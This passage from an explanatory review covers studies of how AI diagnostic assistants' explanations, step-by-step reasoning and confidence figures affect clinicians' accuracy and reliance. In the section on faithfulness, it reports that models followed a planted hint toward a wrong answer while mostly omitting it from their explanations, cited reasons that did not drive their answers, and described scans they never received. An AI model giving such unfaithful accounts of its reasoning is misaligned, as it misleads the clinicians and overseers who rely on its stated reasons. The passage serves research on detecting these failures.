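The team also tracked the dermatologists' eyes, using webcams for most and a dedicated device for 25. Their gaze stopped more often when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, averaging 19.6 stops against 14.2 with the prediction alone and 22.7 against 16.7 with explanations. Evidently they didn't dismiss disagreements at a glance, but they disagreed slightly less often with explanations, in 95 of 753 tracked cases instead of 109. The classifier had scored 86.5% on test images from the same sources,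 better than the dermatologists' average, so agreeing with it more often would have raised their scores even if they were no better at recognising its errors.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Language models let researchers vary the explanation just by changing the prompt. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late November 2025 in which 101 US radiologists typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, each with a short history and one or two scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, already old by then. The output was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

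Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning did best. They scored 12.2 points higher than those working alone, 7.2 higher than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 higher than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, its first answer was right on 13. One extra right answer in 20 can raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows it by up to 5 points, which could be more than half of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the single diagnosis.

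Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases on which the AI did equally well in every format, the advantage disappeared: radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, compared with 77.6% alone. The researchers point out that this comparison drops the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. It also leaves mostly cases that radiologists get right with any kind of help. A hospital choosing a prompt can use the 12.2-point figure as it stands, since it would get the better answers along with the reasoning, but the trial is weaker evidence that the reasoning itself helped.

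How often the radiologists followed the AI is more revealing. The researchers also judged whether each explanation was correct, apart from the diagnosis.

| | AI right, sound explanation | AI right, flawed explanation | AI wrong, sound explanation | AI wrong, flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first answer) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
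| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed far fewer wrong answers than those shown the list, but about as many as those shown the single diagnosis, who had almost no reasoning to check. They also accepted right diagnoses just as readily when the reasoning contained errors. If they had been checking the steps critically, the flawed ones should have put some of them off. The percentages for wrong answers rest on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats, so one unusually tempting error could shift the percentages a good deal.

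The list's poor result is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. They cite a classic experiment in which people failed to notice what was missing from a diagram of possible faults. In the radiologists' trial, the list left out the right diagnosis in 4 of the 20 cases. In three others, the right diagnosis was second, and the radiologists still tended to choose the first.

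Radiologists rated the help about equally useful in every format, so asking which they preferred would not have identified the format that gave the best results. GPT-4 on its own scored higher than all the groups.

### Marking the bleed on a brain scan

Some explanations show the clinician where to look. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Each participant reviewed the same 50 patients in three sessions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, Yesil (2026) reported its main figures in October. The 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced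 participants took part between February and August 2023, and the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Gaube and colleagues found that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. For a clinician who is right 80% of the time alone, that would raise accuracy to 88%. The odds ratio combines the benefits of the prediction and the annotations, and it covers only correct advice, so it doesn't measure how persuasive a misplaced mark would be. Participants didn't read the scans significantly faster with correct, annotated advice than without AI, presumably because they spent time checking the marks.

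Under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance in this trial. With 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a clinician who rejects one in ten of the right answers loses four diagnoses, and would have to be misled by four of the ten wrong answers to lose as many through over-reliance. *Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar result from simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. Rejecting right advice was more common than accepting wrong advice and did more harm, and AI advice raised the professionals' accuracy by only 2 points on average.

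An explanation that makes clinicians somewhat more trusting can be worth including when they reject a lot of good advice, as long as someone tracks how it affects errors. Much of the worry about explanations has been that they make people too trusting.

### What decides whether an explanation helps

Expertise affects how much clinicians gain from an assistant's help in two opposite ways. Less experienced clinicians make more mistakes that correct advice can fix, so they often gain more from any kind of help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports on a chest X-ray study whose researchers suggested that doctors in internal and emergency medicine may benefit especially from explained advice. But to recognise a bad explanation, clinicians need to understand what it refers to. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy,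 the magnified examination of skin, tended to gain slightly more from the named features, while those who rarely used it did worse with the features than with the prediction alone. The 2025 study found no such pattern, but it measured experience by years in dermatology, and a dermatologist can practise for many years without using a dermatoscope much.

Clinicians with similar training can also react differently. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested an image model that explains its estimates of gestational age by comparison with typical examples. They found that clinicians varied in how much they trusted, relied on and benefited from it. An average gain of a point or two may include some people who gain a lot and others who would do better without the explanation. The 20 dermatologists who got worse in the 2025 melanoma study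 might be in the second group.

The task matters because an explanation saves work only if checking it is easier than making the diagnosis from scratch. A head CT consists of many slices, and a bleed may be visible on only a few. Once the software has marked a spot, a radiologist can look there and decide whether it is blood. For a photograph of a rash, the explanation may correctly describe a scaly pink patch, but a dozen diseases can produce one, and a physician who couldn't tell them apart before will not be much better off. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, clinicians could read why the model recommended a dose but had no way to check whether the dose was right.

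Marks and heat maps are also much better at exposing false alarms than missed disease. A radiologist can see the mistake if the software marks a harmless calcification as blood, but if it misses a bleed, it has nothing to mark, and the radiologist must search the whole scan to find the error. The pathologists in Google's interviews worried most about missed tumours for the same reason. When the assistant finds no disease, its known miss rate on that kind of scan is probably more useful than any picture.

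The experiments don't support a ranking of explanation formats. Written reasons had the largest effect on lay people and, on average, the smallest on primary care physicians. Radiologists did best with written reasons, but that trial also gave them better answers. The more promising results came from explanations that gave the clinician something small and specific to look at, such as one named feature or an annotated area. The disappointing ones came from patches of colour that the clinician had to interpret, or from five diagnoses offered at once.

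Developers can often make an existing explanation format easier to check. Software that retrieves similar images could display the closest ones regardless of diagnosis, so a dermatologist might see seven harmless moles along with three melanomas. Written explanations could include the strongest evidence against the AI's diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping explanations short for routine cases and adding similar images or conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. None of the experiments tested these changes. A simple test would be to show clinicians a set of wrong predictions with and without the new explanation and count how many they accept.

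Even a feature that is easy to check may not be the reason for the prediction. In the 2024 melanoma system, the diagnosis followed directly from the features the software had detected. The 2025 version added a separate output for the diagnosis, which made the system more accurate. A dermatologist can still confirm that the grey pattern named on the screen is there, but the software may have called the mole a melanoma for another reason.

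## Checking whether an explanation reports how the assistant decided

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if a clinician finds it convincing. Clinicians can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, and plausibility affects them. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that physicians' trust in a language model depends partly on how coherent its diagnostic reasoning is. Judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

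Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in an 85-year-old mainly because of the patient's age, but its written explanation cites fever and a shadow on the right lung. Both findings are real and are good reasons to suspect pneumonia. A clinician who reads a few such explanations will conclude that the assistant relies on fevers and shadows, and will trust it with old patients who have neither, even though it will overdiagnose pneumonia in those patients. An explanation that cited the patient's age would have sounded foolish, but it would have been much more useful to the clinician.

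*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that a perfectly faithful and complete explanation of an opaque model would be the model itself. It favours having experts verify outputs over generating explanations afterwards. But clinicians rarely need a complete explanation. A statement such as "Age counted for more than the X-ray" can be true even though it leaves out nearly all of the computation.

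### Deleting a finding and asking again

The usual test is to delete a finding cited in the explanation from the case and run the model again. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that finding. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026) applied this test to six language models.

One of their cases is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to pick the most likely of five further findings. It chose low parathyroid hormone, which would fit DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The reasons it gave included the girl's malformed features, her heart defect and her mother's substance use.

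The malformed jaw and palate, which the researchers class as a symptom, were a sound reason to suspect DiGeorge syndrome, but the model gave the same answer when the researchers deleted mention of them. Deleting the mother's substance use didn't change the answer either. When they deleted the heart defect, the model changed its answer to a sign of a blocked bowel.

The score for each case is

faithfulness score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

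Bolla and colleagues give this case 3 out of 5 because they also count "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as causes. But their printed case never mentions the syndrome, and low parathyroid hormone appears only among the answer options. They seem to have had nothing about either cause to delete from the girl's history, so something else may have changed the answer.

The test used 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models were GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B, OpenBioLLM-8B, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy ranged from 55% to 87%, and most are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. On average, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

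| Type of cited concept | Share that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | 19.2% |
| Pathology | 21.2% |
| Diagnostic findings | 26.1% |
| Treatment | 31.1% |
| Anatomy | 31.8% |

### Why the score can mislead

A model can use a finding even when deleting it would not change the answer. Suppose a model diagnoses appendicitis whenever a patient has at least two of three findings: pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and a raised white cell count. If a patient has all three, deleting any one leaves two, so the diagnosis stays the same. An explanation that lists all three therefore scores zero on a test that deletes one finding at a time, even though it names exactly what the model uses. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests that remove one reasoning step at a time.

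Bolla and colleagues sensibly advise clinicians to check that the symptoms in an explanation determine the answer. But symptoms may have scored lowest because exam questions often list several that point to the same disease, so the gap between symptoms and anatomy may reflect how examiners write questions more than how models answer them.

Random variation in a model's answers can raise the score. When the researchers asked a model the same unaltered question ten times, it gave its usual answer about 88% of the time on average. If the answers in the deletion test varied as much, about 12% would have changed even with nothing deleted, which is about half of the 23.3%.

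Chance could also partly explain what the researchers call the "correctness paradox". Deleting a cited concept changed the answer more often when the model had been wrong (39.8%) than when it had been right (21.2%). The researchers suspect that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But a model's answers also vary more between runs on questions that are hard for it, so a wrong answer is more likely to change on any second run. Easy questions may also contain more overlapping clues, so deleting one may not change the answer.

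A better test would rerun the untouched case for comparison and change several findings together. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) changes several findings together to test software that matches patients to clinical trials. When the software rejects a patient, a language model edits the chart to remove the stated reasons, changing as little else as possible. Another model checks that the edited chart makes clinical sense and contains no new reason for rejection. If the software still rejects the patient, its stated reasons can't have been the whole explanation. Editing also lets researchers replace a fever with a normal temperature, which is a clearer change than leaving the temperature out.

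### Planted hints and missing scans

Researchers can be surer of what caused an answer if they plant the cause themselves. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to three leading models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but still followed it.

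A doctor's guess typed into the prompt might have the same effect. The doctor would then get that guess back with clinical reasons attached and could mistake it for an independent second opinion. The experiment doesn't test this, and "the correct answer is B" is a much stronger hint than "I suspect pneumonia", but leaving the guess out has no downside.

Afolabi and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which is weaker evidence than the hints. Only about 10% of the reasoning steps changed the answer when deleted. The researchers report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected.

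The equivalent test for a model that reads scans is to supply a blank image or another patient's scan. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that leading models described images in detail, including signs of disease, when they had received no image. One model ranked first on a standard set of chest X-ray questions without receiving any X-rays. A phrase such as "opacity in the right lower lobe" may therefore come from the wording of the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes the problem to training, which barely penalizes a model for ignoring the image if the wording largely predicts the answer. Its remedy is to train on contrasting images, so that the model is penalized for ignoring them.

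Clinicians can seldom look up faithfulness test results for the assistant they use. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but their testing and reporting methods differ. A hospital could run its own tests by editing a few dozen past cases and giving them to the assistant, provided it also reruns the unedited versions.

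### Does displayed reasoning make people defer?

Many assistants display step-by-step reasoning, or a summary of it, before the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this encourages people to hand over their judgement. Steps such as "first I identify the relevant variables" resemble a person thinking, so readers come to believe the software could judge for them. That alone doesn't make them defer, since people don't ask just anyone to calculate a dose, but they do defer if they also believe its judgement is better than theirs. They may then assume that software that detects pneumonia well is good at diagnosis in general. Lack and colleagues conclude that users should be discouraged from asking models for reasons.

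The November 2026 paper is a conceptual essay with no participants or measurements, so it offers a hypothesis about clinicians but no evidence of how they behave.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) measured deference, but in 752 online participants who played hiring managers. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised them on each candidate using ratings for education and experience. In the second half, participants also saw a personality rating, which the researchers told them the AI didn't have. They then agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning and 81.7% if they saw long reasoning. The extra rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning and by 15.0 points with it, so they still used what they knew, but a little less. A pathologist who knows about a patient's earlier hormone treatment is in a similar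 position if the software doesn't have that information. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might defer less because they are more confident, or more because the reasoning uses their own jargon.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for them to solve, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

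| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Reasons for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by 2. It gave the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, as showing reasons for and against the answer. These results are more favorable to full reasoning than their conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only reasons for and against help them tell the difference. With only 25 people in each group, several of these differences could be due to chance. Reasons against an answer are still worth testing on clinicians, because no other format in the experiment clearly lowered acceptance of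 wrong answers.

The radiologists described earlier accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when the assistant gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only an answer. However, Spitzer and colleagues tested too few wrong diagnoses to rule out that the reasoning moderately raised or lowered that rate.

### The case for reasons that are not the real ones

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations produced after the fact can help clinicians even if they don't match the model's computation. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Human experts also give reasons that differ from the process behind their judgements, and people rely on them anyway.

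There is good evidence for the last point. In 1993, 35 general practitioners around Plymouth rated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering*, Evans, Harries and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each of 13 facts had influenced each doctor, then asked the doctors how much they thought each fact had influenced them. Of 34 doctors, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but the regression detected this effect in only 7 of the 33 whose ratings could be analysed. It may have missed weak influences. When doctors said they had ignored a fact, they usually had. But a Swedish study of 38 doctors, *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* (2000), found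 that they had good insight into their own strategies.

A human colleague's reasons can be useful even when they don't accurately describe how the colleague decided, but then they are a poor guide to what the colleague will do next.

An example from Hatherley and colleagues shows the limit of their own defence. A manager says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money, but his real reason is fear for his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but anyone who finds the money and asks again will still be refused.

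They also cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Explanations that do this are useful, but they are also at least partly faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of ordinary model behaviour in this way. In some cases, nobody could have predicted the model's action from its written reasoning, even though the reasoning gave no false cause.

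An unfaithful explanation can still help a clinician decide what to check. The newborn's doctor can measure her calcium and parathyroid hormone and order a genetic test. The doctor has also confirmed her heart defect and knows that it is associated with DiGeorge syndrome, so they can use it to explain the suspicion to her parents. Both uses rely on evidence from the patient and on medical knowledge, so it doesn't matter how GPT-4o-mini arrived at its answer.

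Faithfulness matters when the clinician wants to learn about the assistant. An unfaithful explanation can't show which patients the assistant will get wrong, and the assistant may have used age or sex even if its explanation doesn't mention them. Confirming that the patient has a cited finding, such as a cleft palate, doesn't show that the assistant reasoned well. If the clinician had already taken that finding into account, reading about it again adds no evidence.

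The same caution applies when a cited finding turns out to be false. If the girl's jaw and palate were normal, her doctor would have one less reason to suspect DiGeorge syndrome. But GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer without those findings, so the mistake would be a poor reason to dismiss its answer.

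## Showing how far to trust each answer

A clinician can use an assistant's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, even if the reasons it gives aren't the real ones. The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 answers given an 80% estimate are right. If only 60 are, the assistant is overconfident, and a clinician who trusts its estimates will accept too many wrong answers.

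To measure miscalibration, researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an assistant marks 60 answers 90% sure and gets 48 right (80%), and marks 40 answers 70% sure and gets 28 right (70%). The gaps are 10 points and 0, so

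expected calibration error = (60 ÷ 100) × 10 + (40 ÷ 100) × 0 = 6 points

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had six models, mostly from 2025, answer 2,000 medical exam questions and rate their certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, the gap between certainty and accuracy, at 6 points, and answered 88.6% of questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 answered more correctly (90.4%) but was overconfident, with an error of 9.4 points. The average error across models ranged from 4.1 points on skin disease to 14.1 on social and preventive medicine, so an overall figure may be a poor guide to a clinician's own specialty. Some of this variation is due to chance, since each specialty had only 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that is 80% sure of each of 25 answers will often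 get 18 or 22 right instead of 20.

An assistant that is right in 80 of 100 cases and marks every answer 80% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help the clinician find the 20 errors. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right about a heart tracing and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's averages were 75.1% and 72.7%. ChatGPT's figures were closer to its real accuracy, but neither model's confidence could have helped a doctor much in deciding which tracings to read again.

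### Where the figure comes from

An image classifier calculates a probability for each disease to produce its answer. Developers can compare these probabilities with confirmed diagnoses and rescale them to match, but the correction holds only for similar patients. A probability that is right at a hospital where 30 in 100 X-rayed patients have pneumonia will probably be too high at a clinic where 5 in 100 do.

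A language model calculates probabilities too, but for the next piece of a word. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", which a model wrote in five pieces. The first piece, "Ant", had a low probability and the rest had high ones, so the average came to 0.754. If, for example, the first piece had a probability of 10% and the other four had 92% each, the average would be 76%, but the model would have only about a 7% chance of writing the whole name. Even that 7% is the chance that the model writes the phrase, not the chance that the patient has the condition. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), these probabilities also become less reliable when developers train a model on human feedback.

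The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, as Boie and colleagues did. This works even when the developer keeps the model's internal probabilities private, and clinicians can understand the result. But *Just how sure are you?* reports that these confidence figures are poorly calibrated unless the developer trains the model further.

Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers match, but a model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, where accuracy was little better than guessing, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

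The researchers then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and had the model reconsider. Depending on the set of questions, it changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning that the original may have been wrong, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

The usefulness of agreement among separate models depends on whether they make the same mistakes, though such agreement seems more reassuring, like a second opinion from another hospital. Suppose two models each answer 90% of five-option questions correctly. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, they will agree on a wrong answer in about 1 of every 400 questions. If they always err on the same questions and pick the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, they will agree on a wrong answer in about 35 of every 400.

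*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that process images and text were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to share their errors, so agreement between models may become weaker evidence that an answer is right as models improve.

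Agreement between models is a weaker sign that an answer is right once the models have consulted each other. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), medical models agreed more after consultation but were no more accurate. If a system referred the remaining disagreements to a clinician, it would refer one question in five, and the error rate on those questions would be hardly higher than on the rest. Developers who want to use disagreement as a warning should record each model's answer before the models consult each other.

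### Counting the same shadow twice

Once the clinician and the assistant each have an opinion, the clinician has to combine them. Bayes' rule, the standard way to do this, is easiest to apply in odds. A 30% suspicion of disease is odds of 3 to 7. If a new finding is six times as likely with the disease as without it, the odds become 18 to 7, which is 18 chances in 25, or 72%.

new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding with the disease ÷ probability without it)

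A flag from an AI can count as a finding, and its likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the disease who are flagged divided by the share without it who are flagged. If the software flags 90% of patients who have the disease and 15% of those who don't, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 6.

But suppose the radiologist's 30% suspicion came from a shadow on the film, and the software flagged the film because of the same shadow. The flag rates should then be compared only among patients who have such a shadow. The software might flag 99% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it, a ratio of only 1.1. Multiplying the odds by 1.1 gives 3.3 to 7, or a 32% chance of disease. A radiologist who multiplies by 6 instead counts the shadow twice, because the 30% estimate was already based on it.

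A probability on the screen is also easy to misread. Suppose 5% of patients have the disease and the software gives this one a 20% chance. That raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75, so the output is evidence for the disease, though a radiologist who suspected 30% might find the lower figure reassuring. If the software used information the radiologist didn't have, the radiologist's estimate should rise from 30% to 67%. If it used only the film the radiologist has already read, the estimate should change much less and may fall.

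No confidence figure settles which of these applies. The clinician has to know what the assistant worked from.

### What radiologists do with a probability

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested how closely radiologists follow this rule. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without probabilities from CheXpert, an image model from 2019. The study measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

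In the August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues report that CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, the gap between their estimates and CheXpert's shrank by about 18%, but their estimates became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Average performance stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists improved when CheXpert gave a disease a very low probability, but got worse when it gave a middling one. They also improved on cases where they would have been unsure alone, but got worse where they would have confidently ruled the disease out. A radiologist who correctly combined their own assessment with CheXpert's prediction would not get worse on average in any of these situations, because they could always ignore the extra information.

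To explain the pattern, the researchers fitted a version of the odds rule with a weight on each opinion:

odds with AI = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (own odds)^d

Someone who correctly combines two independent opinions gives each a weight of 1. The best-fitting weights for the radiologists were 0.26 for the AI's opinion and 0.88 for their own. They also behaved as if the two opinions were independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

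For the radiologist with a 30% suspicion and a flag worth a factor of 6, these weights give about 43%. That is much too low if the software has noticed something new (72%) and too high if it has only picked up the same shadow (32%). Judging by their recommendations, the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease, which makes follow-up worthwhile once the probability exceeds one third. So if the software has only picked up the same shadow, the 43% estimate leads to a follow-up that the correct 32% would not justify.

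Radiologists give too little weight to what the AI adds to their own information and too much to what it repeats. Advising them to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but worsen the second.

The weights are less certain than the pattern they explain. They come from the 68 radiologists who judged the same patients with and without AI, in an analysis the researchers had not specified in advance. The experiment measured the harm from middling probabilities directly, so that finding doesn't depend on the weights. CheXpert is also old, but the radiologists had a fairly good introduction to it. They received its performance figures and 50 worked examples, and learned that it used only the X-ray. These disclosures did not prevent the double counting, but there was no comparison group without them, so the experiment can't show whether they reduced it.

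Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually send a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's opinion with their own better. Experience might change how they weigh the two opinions. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The drop suggests growing trust, but it doesn't show whether they became better at choosing which findings to reject.

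Clinicians' own calibration may matter too. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and found that, among those of similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This is plausible because a radiologist who is always certain has no reason to consider a second opinion. But the effect was small, about half a percentage point for a substantial difference in calibration, and was not statistically significant when Martin measured calibration in another common way.

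### Flawed advice and a traffic light

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of giving physicians advice with no indication of its reliability. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

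*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of nerve and muscle. The recommended diagnosis was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and the recommendation cited an electromyogram that the physicians had never received.

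Physicians offered some flawed ChatGPT advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered only sound advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%. The first group's advice was flawed in only three of their six cases, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the first group scored about 62% for the leading diagnosis on the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

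Because the trial had no group without advice, it can't separate the effect of receiving flawed recommendations from the effect of missing good ones on the same cases. It does show that a 20-hour course is not enough to protect physicians from errors like these.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tried a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately flawed. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each case.

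Three models produced the rating: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the model that was giving the advice. Each stated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software took the average. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the colours:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's general accuracy;
- orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%;
- green only if it was 100%.

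Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising for cues that take a second to read, but the true benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to large.

The physicians saw both cues or neither, so the trial can't show which one helped. A general accuracy figure may make physicians warier of every recommendation, which helps when half the recommendations are wrong, as in this trial. With an assistant that errs in one case out of twenty, the same wariness could cause more errors than it prevents. The light can make physicians suspicious of particular recommendations, so it could remain useful as assistants improve. Adding one group that sees only the accuracy figure and another that sees only the light would show how much each cue helps.

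The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in practice. Because the researchers had altered the recommendations, GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it might never have given, and there was no particular reason for the other two models to make the same mistake. An assistant is likely to endorse its own errors, and the other models may well endorse them too. The light would then be orange or green instead of red. A hospital could measure how often this happens by collecting the assistant's real errors and counting how many get a red light.

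### A probability or a reason

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an April 2026 study, Cohen, Feng and colleagues compared probabilities with written explanations on visual puzzles, where participants had to work out the missing panel in a pattern, and on logic questions from the US law school admission test. The participants were not acting as clinicians. For both tasks, the researchers chose items so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

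| | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Logic questions, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

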